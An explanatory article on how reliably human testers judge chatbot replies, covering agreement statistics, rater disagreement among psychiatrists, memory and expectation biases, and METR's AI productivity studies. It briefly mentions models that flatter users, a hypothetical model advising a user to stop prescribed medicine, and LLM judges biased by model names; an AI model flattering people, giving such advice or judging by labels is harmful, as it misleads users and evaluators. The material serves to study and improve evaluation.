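The percentage of replies on which two testers give the same verdict is a misleading measure of agreement when most replies are unremarkable. Suppose two testers each mark five of the same 100 replies as flattering, with only one in common. They agree on 92 of the 100, but 91 of those are replies that neither marked.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the testers' disagreement with what chance would produce:

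$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same reply. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from all the ratings, regardless of reply. In the example, $D_o$ is 8% and $D_e$ is about 9.5%, so alpha is only 0.16. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the testers agree no more than they would if their ratings were shuffled among the replies.

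Alpha can also be negative, which means that two ratings of the same reply differ more, on average, than two ratings picked at random. This can easily happen when testers use different parts of the scale, even if each is perfectly consistent and neither ranks the replies in the opposite order to the other. If one tester gives every reply a 4 and the other gives every reply a 2, the squared difference between their ratings of any reply is always 4. Two ratings picked at random differ only about half the time, so their average squared difference is about 2, and alpha is about −1.

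The other common measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ measures how much judges differ in overall strictness. $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ covers all other variation, including one judge's dislike of a particular reply and inconsistency. The correlation between replies to one prompt is the same kind of ratio, but a high ICC between judges is desirable because it means that one judge's rating predicts another's well. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

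### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Mental health professionals share training and a diagnostic manual, so we might expect them to agree with one another more than professional chatbot testers do. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested agreement among three certified psychiatrists. The team wrote messages from imaginary users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

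The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, which is far more preparation than a vibe check normally involves. Then each separately rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which reply.

| Factor | ICC for a single rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Gap between highest and lowest rater's average |
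|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 1.69 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 0.82 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 1.24 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 0.73 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 0.69 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 0.40 |

Every intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters, was in the poor range. With all the ratings pooled, the ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the replies.

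Jafari and colleagues report one factor with a negative alpha in their abstract and four in their results section. Both counts fit the table. Four alphas are below zero, but the confidence intervals for empathy and the two harm factors include zero, so on those factors the psychiatrists agreed about as much as they would by chance. Only the interval for boundaries (−0.244 to −0.160) is entirely below zero.

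The boundaries factor covers whether a reply makes clear what an AI model can't do and recommends professional help where needed. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. A's rating was almost no help in predicting C's, since C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4 and to 92% of all replies. The paper, however, describes this as one rater scoring low when another scored high. The small positive ICC also implies that the raters agreed slightly about which replies were better. The negative alpha comes from raters using different parts of the scale, as with the testers who always give a 4 and a 2.

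In interviews after the ratings, the psychiatrists gave different accounts of what makes a good reply. Rater A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed those that couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made someone close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which a model can't see. On boundaries, Rater C gave high marks only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if it didn't pose as therapy and suggested seeing a professional.

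Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagree on principle and that more training would not have removed the disagreement. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where one rater gave a 2 to 92% of replies, too many to be accidental. But the wording of the scale probably made the disagreement worse. Level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and also oversteps into diagnosis, while level 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A reply that has no disclaimer, stays out of diagnosis and recommends a doctor has no obvious place on this scale. Rater C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the good advice.

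The harm ratings are harder to interpret. On the printed scale, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, yet the paper treats high scores as meaning more harm. Rater C's average was 4.73. If the printed scale is right, C judged the replies safer than any other rater did, and the paper is wrong to describe C as seeing more danger in them. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and experiments on choice blindness have found that people can give sensible reasons for choices they never made.

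The abstract reports greater disagreement about suicide and self-harm than about any other category. The three ratings typically lay 0.598 points from their average for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. Replies about hallucinations were marginally higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD is probably real, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. The extreme cases are stronger evidence, because seven of the ten replies with the widest disagreement were about suicide or self-harm, while those topics made up a fifth of the set.

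The eight ratings were also not independent of one another. Severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists hardly distinguished between them. Empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.901 for Rater B, but only 0.051 for Rater C. A tester who reports that a model is warm, careful and well informed may similarly be describing one overall impression rather than three separate judgments.

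### What makes judges agree

Judges agree much more when the question is about something they can point to in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication specialists rate 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People, not AI models, wrote the supportive messages, and all three specialists were also co-authors of the paper. Across 21 questions, alpha ranged from 0.29 to 0.78, with a median of 0.55, compared with the psychiatrists' pooled alpha of 0.147.

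Two of the questions are easy to compare because the same specialists answered both about the same 50 exchanges on the same three-point scale. One was whether the response tried to explore the person's feelings and experiences, usually by asking about them. The other was whether it communicated an understanding of them. Pairs of specialists agreed much more on exploring than on understanding, with median weighted kappas of 0.76 and 0.29. Agreement was also high, at 0.77, on whether someone gave practical advice. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

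*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ratings of model replies. Four raters judged 449 model-days, each covering one model's replies on one day. Their single-rater ICC was 0.82 for the model's stage of recognition and 0.51 for a rating called interpretation. Agreement was slightly higher, at 0.84, on the day when the model first treated the situation as a clinical matter. Raters often differed about a particular day but seldom about when the model's approach changed.

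Tone seems especially hard to agree on. In *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal health assistant, doctors and other experts agreed little about communication quality, which covers readability, flow and tone. Many of the things testers are asked to notice, such as flattery, condescension or coldness, are matters of tone.

A clear question doesn't fully explain why raters agree. For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 ratings of how harmful eight models' replies were, from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Trained annotators, who did not know which model they were rating, judged replies to the same 726 provocative prompts in two rounds. Alpha was 0.936 for GPT-4o, which is almost perfect agreement, but 0.276 for GPT-5, about as low as the psychiatrists' best ICC.

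| Model | Alpha | Raters agreed exactly | Ratings marked as plain refusals | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.936 | 79% | 63% | 9% |
| Qwen Omni | 0.912 | 67% | 40% | 18% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.620 | 46% | 1% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.360 | 71% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.276 | 62% | 0.4% | 5% |

All the models in the table except GPT-4o were in the second round, in which the same 12 annotators used the same scale on replies to the same prompts. Their alpha was 0.912 on Qwen Omni and 0.276 on GPT-5, so the gap must come from the replies, not from the annotators' skill or the wording of the scale. Qwen Omni often gave a flat refusal, which nobody would call harmful, and when it did answer, the reply was quite often very harmful. Both kinds of reply are easy to judge. GPT-5 almost never gave a flat refusal, and 87% of its ratings were "not at all harmful" or "mildly harmful",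 a distinction on which reasonable people differ. Pixtral Large also refused very rarely, but its replies covered the whole range of harm, and its alpha was between the other two.

Gwet's AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance, handles lopsided ratings better. It was 0.948 for GPT-4o and 0.928 for GPT-5, so by this measure the annotators agreed about equally well on both models. In practice they did, since most disagreements about GPT-5 were by a single step. Alpha is stricter because it measures whether the annotators could tell replies apart, and for GPT-5 they mostly couldn't.

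The same thing happens when expert judges see a batch of similar work. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) had four experienced assessors rate the same handful of counselling sessions. Their ratings were within one point of each other 94% of the time, but alpha was only 0.24 because the sessions varied little. In the delusions study, alpha was negative for four models even though the raters agreed most on those models. None of the four got beyond the lowest stage, so almost every rating was the same.

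The psychiatrists' ratings typically lay only about half a point from their average, so their low ICC may reflect four capable models giving replies of similar quality. If the replies had varied twice as much (four times the variance) and the psychiatrists had made errors of the same size, the pooled ICC would have been (4 × 0.269) / (4 × 0.269 + 0.731), or 0.60 instead of 0.27. Including some very bad replies could therefore have made the same three psychiatrists look fairly reliable.

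Testers usually work in the harder conditions. When they compare a new model with its predecessor, they look for a small difference in manner between two sets of mostly competent replies, so the low agreement figures are the relevant ones. An agreement score from one model doesn't carry over to the next, as the pair of GPT models shows.

Ford and colleagues also roughly compared the two reasons for disagreement by modelling how the prompt and the annotator each affected whether a reply was marked as a plain refusal. An annotator one standard deviation more inclined than average to mark refusals had about 2.2 times the odds of doing so. A prompt whose effect was one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds by 6.6. For a fairly clear-cut judgment like this, two testers with different prompts will disagree mainly because of the prompts. For tone or helpfulness, differences between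 testers probably matter much more.

### How many judges an average needs

If judges' errors are independent, averaging several ratings cancels some of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ judges, where $\rho$ is the ICC for a single judge:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For the three psychiatrists, it gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which is exactly the value that Jafari and colleagues report for their averaged ratings. Solving for $k$ gives the number of judges needed to reach a target reliability $\rho^*$:

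$$k = \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho)}{\rho(1-\rho^*)}$$

| Reliability of one judge | Judges needed for an average with reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.087 (the psychiatrists on boundaries) | 42 |
| 0.269 (the psychiatrists, all factors pooled) | 11 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1 |

Few companies have 11 experienced testers read the same replies. Panels of three are common, but they are enough only when individual judges already agree moderately well. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), three people rated each model-written interpretation of what someone had said. The ICC was 0.49 to 0.55 for one rater, and by the formula it rises to 0.74 to 0.78 for the average of three.

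Experts who rated simulated counselling sessions between AI models had a level of agreement closer to that of the psychiatrists. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports single-rater ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five scales. Eight to ten experts rated each session, which should raise the reliability of their average ratings to between 0.67 and 0.78. The fifth scale had an ICC of 0.03, and its average remained unreliable. Experts needed to see clients resist or waver to judge it, and the simulated clients rarely did either.

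Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the specialists' median rating about as well as the specialists agreed with one another (a median kappa of 0.60 against 0.58). Agreement was 0.33 for ordinary people recruited online. But the model tended to do badly on the questions that had divided the specialists. In *MATRI*, agreement between the model judge and the experts on communication quality was 0.045, which is close to zero. Using a model judge makes it easier to assess many more replies, but it doesn't make a vague question clearer.

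High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judges are right, either. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the support. On six of the nine qualities, the online raters agreed more closely with the recipients than the specialists did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. That may be only because the online raters and the recipients were both generous. But experts can agree on what good support looks like and still misjudge how it felt to the recipients.

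### What an average can't settle

The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that judges differ only by error around a common answer. When judges want different things, there is no common answer for their average to approach. The three psychiatrists' average score for boundaries was 3.16, and on the printed scale a 3 means a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still mildly over-directive. Rater A thought the replies handled their limits well enough and Rater C thought nearly all of them failed to, so the average matches neither rater's view.

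The average rating from 42 psychiatrists would be stable, so another 42 psychiatrists would probably put the replies in much the same order. But the average would still depend on how many people like A and how many like C were on the panel, and recruiting from a different kind of clinic could shift it. A stable average describes the panel's mix of opinions, but it can't show whether an AI model ought to remind a distressed person that it isn't a doctor.

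Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer training would help, because it might just pressure experts to conform. They suggest that raters declare their approach beforehand, that developers keep ratings separate by approach, and that replies with wide disagreement get more careful human review. Kumar and colleagues, however, note that communication researchers normally train raters repeatedly until they reach an agreed threshold, and that their own specialists had almost no such training. Trained raters have reached an alpha of 0.73 on a related scheme for judging supportive conversation.

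Whether testers should be trained to agree depends on the task. A team that wants to count something should train its testers to apply the same definition. But if it wants to know how people with different needs will respond to a model, it should let testers keep their own standards.

It often helps to separate the question of what a reply does from the question of what it should do. Raters A and C would presumably agree on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, but still disagree on whether it has to. Testers may also differ over whether the checklist reply to the bakery prompt counts as flattery. If the rate of flattery is 15% when such replies are excluded and 25% when they are included, and half of a large panel includes them, the average will settle at 20%. It is more useful to report that 15% of replies contain gushing praise and another 10% help with a risky plan without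 any warning. Readers can then decide what to call flattery.

### Agreement with oneself

Testers disagree partly because each of them would rate the same reply differently on another day. The psychiatrists rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from this inconsistency. It can't explain Rater C's row of 2s, but it could explain some of the scatter on the other factors.

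The best-known data on self-agreement among experts come from wine. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, studied 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, three of which were secretly poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about those they liked.

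In a follow-up, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) proposed that a judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 to count as an expert. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met this standard.

Testers have some advantages over wine judges, because a transcript doesn't change the way poured wine does and they can reread it as often as they like. But a tester who remembers a reply may repeat their earlier verdict from memory, so a second reading a few minutes later will make them look more consistent than they are.

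Testers' own inconsistency limits how closely their ratings can agree, even if they share the same standards. The highest correlation to expect between two testers is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If each has a reliability of 0.6, their ratings can't be expected to correlate above 0.6. The German counselling study used this relationship to correct for its raters' unreliability. Ratings of the same sessions on two different measures correlated at 0.57 before the correction and about 0.86 after it. Two testers can therefore hold quite similar views even if their ratings correlate only modestly.

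Inconsistency also distorts measured behaviour rates, especially for rare behaviours. Suppose a tester reverses one in five yes-or-no verdicts on a second reading. If errors are equally likely in both directions, about 11% of the verdicts on any one reading are wrong. If the model flatters in 5% of replies, this tester will report about 15%, because ordinary replies wrongly marked as flattering outnumber the flattering ones. If the next version flatters in 10%, the tester will report 19%. Because the reported difference is smaller than the real one and the noise is greater, an 80% chance of detecting the change takes about 1,480 conversations with each model instead of 432.

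Testers can measure their own consistency with little effort. A colleague removes the ratings from 20 replies the tester rated the previous week and shuffles those replies in with new ones to make a batch of 100. If the tester rates four or more of the 20 differently the second time, the definition of the behaviour probably needs tightening before anyone counts how often it occurs.

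## How do memory, expectation and order change what a tester reports?

Testers usually write their reports from memory after the last conversation. They generally know which model they used and have often read other people's opinions of it. These conditions can change a report even when the model's replies stay the same. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1940s, mostly with tasks unrelated to AI. Researchers have tested the effects of expectation, a reply's position on the screen, and choice blindness (failing to notice that someone has swapped one's choice) on people judging AI systems. The effects of memory, first impressions, contrast and fatigue on AI testers are inferred from other tasks.

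### Remembering the alarming reply

Availability bias is judging something to be frequent because examples of it come easily to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Availability* (1973). In one experiment, they played people a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to recall the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them picked the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group.

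An alarming reply probably works like a famous name. Suppose a tester holds 41 conversations with a new model. Forty of the replies are ordinary, and in the other the model advises a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The observed rate is 2.4%, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%. A week later, the tester remembers the alarming reply and one in ten of the ordinary ones. That makes five replies, one of them alarming, so dangerous advice now seems to make up 20% of what the model wrote. In general,

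$$\text{remembered share} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

where $p$ is the share of striking replies in the session, $a$ is the chance of remembering a striking reply and $b$ is the chance of remembering an ordinary one. Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ matters. If it is 10, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies will seem to occur in 9%, and one that occurs in 5% will seem to occur in 34%.

The tester should still report the alarming reply at once, because it shows that the model can give such advice, but should not use it to estimate how often the model does so.

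A tester who logs every conversation and judges each reply right after reading it can report the rate as 1 in 41. The tester should also rerun the alarming prompt, say 20 times in new chats. If 12 of the replies contain the same advice, the prompt reliably triggers it, and the next step is to find out how many users write anything similar. If none of the replies contain it, the rate for that prompt is probably below 14%. In both cases, the new count should exclude the original reply, since that reply is why the tester chose the prompt.

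Comparisons with an older model are even less reliable, since the ratio of $a$ to $b$ can change as memories age. If testers forget ordinary replies faster than striking ones, the ratio might be 20 for a model the tester used last spring and 10 for the one they used last week. Two models that each gave one alarming reply in 41 would then seem to have given them 33% and 20% of the time, and the tester would report an improvement. If the tester has instead forgotten the old model's failures faster than its ordinary replies, they will report a decline.

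### Endings and bad moments

Memory also reduces a long experience to a few moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seemed to judge each trial by roughly its worst moment and its last, a pattern called the peak-end rule.

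Suppose a tester would score the ten replies in a session 6, 7, 6, 7, 2, 6, 7, 6, 7 and 8. The average is 6.2, and the peak-end figure, the average of the worst reply and the last one, is 5. If the 2 and the 8 trade places, the overall average is still 6.2, but the peak-end figure drops to 2. It is a guess that a chat session leaves the same kind of memory as cold water. If it does, that is a problem for vibe checks, because the tester decides when to stop, and someone who stops in exasperation ends the session badly. Testers can avoid this by scoring each reply as it arrives, averaging the scores, and fixing the number of replies beforehand.

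Bad events also tend to weigh more than good ones of the same size, which psychologists call negativity bias. Susan Fiske (1980) showed people slides of strangers behaving well or badly, to a mild or extreme degree, and asked how likeable each stranger was. People looked longer at the bad and the extreme behaviour, and gave it more weight in their ratings. A tester who reads forty polite replies and one rude one is in a similar position, and if they were hired to find faults, their job pushes them the same way. A list of faults is useful to developers, but it doesn't show how the model usually behaves. The tester could attach five replies picked at random from the log, so readers see the worst reply next to some typical ones.

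### First impressions and other people's verdicts

Solomon Asch (1946) described a person to one group as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and read another group the same words in reverse order. The people who heard "intelligent" first formed a better impression of the person. They seemed to interpret the later words in light of the earlier ones, so stubbornness in someone intelligent sounded like firmness.

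By analogy, a short reply late in a session may seem efficient to a tester whose first exchange went very well and evasive to one whose first exchange went badly. Testers get one start or the other by chance. With the bakery prompt, 15% of testers will get a gushing reply on the first try, and they may then see flattery in replies that other testers consider merely polite. Rating the replies again in shuffled order would reveal most of this effect, provided that the tester no longer remembers the session well.

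Anchoring is the influence of an early value on later judgments. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, even though a number from a wheel had no bearing on the question.

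A published verdict is a more persuasive anchor than a random number because it contains real information. Using it may even make a tester's own estimate more accurate, but that estimate is then no longer an independent second opinion. If reading the same verdict gives ten testers' errors a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their ten reports carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. A company might easily mistake the testers' agreement for strong confirmation. Testers should write their notes and scores before they read anyone else's, and the company should collect all the notes before circulating any of them.

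### The model used just before

An early value can pull later judgments toward itself or push them away, and the push away is called a contrast effect. Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958) had people lift a series of weights and sort them by heaviness. People judged the weights to be heavier when they also lifted a reference weight about as heavy as the heaviest in the series, but lighter when the reference was far heavier than any in the series.

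Testers have usually been using other models, which can affect how a new one seems to them. A mildly flattering model may seem stern after a week with one that praises everything, but its flattery may go unnoticed after a week with one that flatters only slightly more. Two testers who normally use different products can therefore describe the same model in opposite terms. Neither is likely to mention what they were using the day before, though it would take only one line in their notes.

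When a tester compares two models, the order in which they read the replies also matters. Suppose the new model's replies deserve half a point more than the old model's, and the tester gives an extra point to whichever reply they read second. They will report that the new model is 1.5 points better if they always read it second, and half a point worse if they always read it first. Reading the new model first for half the prompts and second for the other half gives the correct average lead of half a point.

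Tossing a coin for each prompt would balance the order on average, but with ten prompts there is an 11% chance that one of the two models goes first eight times or more. It is better to assign five prompts to each order and then shuffle them. Balancing doesn't fully remove contrast, because the better reply can look better than it is after the worse one, and the worse reply can look worse than it is after the better one. The tester would then usually pick the right winner but exaggerate the margin. A tester who cares about the margin can compare only the replies that came first for each prompt.

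If a tester finishes with the old model before starting on the new one, fatigue is likely to make them miss more of the new model's faults. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a jump of double length. They began to miss more of the jumps after the first half hour. Reading replies is more interesting than watching a clock, so a tester's attention may well decline more slowly. But suppose a tester catches 90% of subtle flattery in the first hour and 75% in the second. Two identical models that flatter in 20% of replies will then appear to do so in 18% and 15%, and the one tested second will look more candid. Mixing the two models' replies throughout the session spreads the effect of fatigue evenly between them.

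### The last reply on the screen

People can also prefer an option because of its position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a paper on choice blindness, describes a classic demonstration in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which was best. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people explained their choice by supposed differences between the stockings.

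Position also affects how people rank chatbot replies, but the effect seems to be much weaker. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four models' replies, shown in random order. If position had no effect, each position would have received about 25% of the top ranks. The shares were 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6%, and only the last position had a statistically significant advantage. Position probably matters less here because the replies, unlike the stockings, differ in content.

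A tester who always puts the new model last of four would raise its share of top ranks by about 3.6 percentage points. In 30 rankings, chance alone typically moves a model's share by about eight points, so luck would be the larger concern. Over thousands of rankings, luck averages out but the advantage from position remains. Random order is therefore essential in large comparisons and an easy precaution in small ones.

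### What a tester expects

People who expect a treatment to work often feel better even after taking a sugar pill. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) tested for a similar effect with AI. The researchers gave 369 people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI system was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, based on either their webcam image or their mistakes. No such system existed, and everyone received puzzles of the same difficulty. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and they still thought so after finishing. Their error rate did not differ significantly from that of people who weren't told about an AI system.

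In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles with and without the supposed AI. They rated their performance higher when they thought the AI was helping, but again their error rate did not change significantly. Kosch and colleagues conclude that placebo effects of AI affect how well people think they did.

Other experiments have also found that beliefs about AI can affect performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people worked better and faster with a fake AI system even when the researchers had told them to expect it to do badly. *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions* (2024) reports that students scored higher when a tip was labelled "LLM-generated", whether or not an LLM had written it. The proposed explanation is that the label made students read the tip more critically. If that is right, beliefs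 about AI can change how hard people work, and a tester excited about a new model may write more careful prompts for it than they did for the old one.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a tester reading launch publicity. Each of 162 American online workers used one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before starting, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page about the model they were about to use, a third saw one about a stronger model from the same family, and the rest saw one about a weaker model from that family. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

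Before using the model, people who had seen the stronger description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who had seen the weaker one rated it at 4.79. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 68% of the time. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model and did not vary with the description. GPT-5 scored that work, including some it had helped to produce. It may have favoured its own work, but that would not hide a difference between descriptions of the same model.

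The paper's title overstates its result, since people did revise their opinions towards the model they had actually used. Morabito and colleagues report that opinions rose when the model met people's expectations, while the quality of the work did not predict the change. But asking whether a model met one's expectations is almost the same as asking whether one's opinion of it has improved, so the strong relationship between the answers is not very surprising.

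The researchers did not recruit professional testers. The description influenced frequent chatbot users as much as it influenced other participants, which suggests that experience offers little protection. But a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference, and using chatbots often is not the same as practice in judging them.

The description also changed the conversations. On the acronym task, people who thought they had the stronger model sent more and shorter messages, mostly giving orders. People who thought they had the weaker one sent fewer, longer and more collaborative messages. The acronyms the first group submitted were also about twice as close to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1). A log can't correct for this, because the conversation it records would have gone differently under another name. Testers can at least write their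 prompts before they know which model will receive them, and a colleague can hide the model's name.

A label can change how people rate a model even if the label is not about quality. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 people a choice between a large and a small language model. Showing the models' energy use raised the odds of choosing the small one more than twelvefold. People who chose the small model wrote similar prompts to the others but reported lower satisfaction and quality. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Because people chose their own model, the two groups may have differed from the start, so the evidence is weaker than random assignment would have given.

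The effect of expectation is hardest to detect when the tester suspects something vague. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that it can be very hard to pin down what is off about an odd model, and that testing one can mean "trying to convince yourself that a model is either good or bad" (Lambert, 2025). A tester with a vague suspicion can count every ambiguous reply as confirmation. If the tester writes down beforehand which replies would count against the suspicion, the test can show that it is wrong.

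Using a language model as the judge does not remove the influence of names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged one another's writing with true labels, false labels or none. Gemini's preference for a text rose from 11% to 51% when the text carried Claude's name. These figures don't show how large the effect is in people, but anyone who uses a model as a neutral check should remove the names first.

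### Believing that AI saved time

Some impressions are about the tester's own work, such as that a model "saves me hours" or "finds bugs twice as fast". The best test of such beliefs is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, nearly all of which were randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

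| Who estimated the effect of AI on the time a task takes | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers believed AI cut an hour-long task to 48 minutes, but with AI it took about 71. The slowdown's confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the developers' estimate was 22 percentage points too optimistic, so the evidence that they misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence for a large slowdown.

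The measured times came from the developers, who recorded how long they had spent on each task when they finished it. Even so, they were wrong about what those times added up to. This is a strong argument for logging each case at the time instead of relying on an overall impression afterwards.

Their mistake is understandable, because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without, and can only guess how long it would have taken the other way. Task times also vary greatly. If they typically differ from their average by 60%, detecting a 20% change requires about 141 tasks in each condition, by the formula for ratings. Nobody could reliably notice a change of that size over a few weeks of work. A tester who says that a new model makes them 20% faster than the last one is making the same kind of comparison, usually with fewer tasks.

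The slowdown is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the original study (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

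The developers' beliefs about AI distorted the measurement. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the largest gains, and METR believes the true speed-up in early 2026 was larger than the estimate. Testers who choose their own tasks can skew their results in the same way, because their choices depend on what they already think the model can do.

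METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study had no group without AI, but it is good evidence that newer models can speed up this kind of work considerably.

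METR's 2025 trial is weak evidence about what AI tools do now. Its finding about self-perception has held up better, though few researchers have tested it in the same way. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, it knew of no study besides its own trial that had collected both self-estimates and measured times from the same people. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the medians for how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

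The tendency also appears in much simpler tasks, such as arithmetic and spell-checking. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such tasks with 2,691 people. People often used AI when it was inefficient, overestimated the time and effort it saved, and underestimated how often they had used it. Those who had already used AI in a session were more likely to use it again, and their misjudgment of the time it saved became more entrenched.

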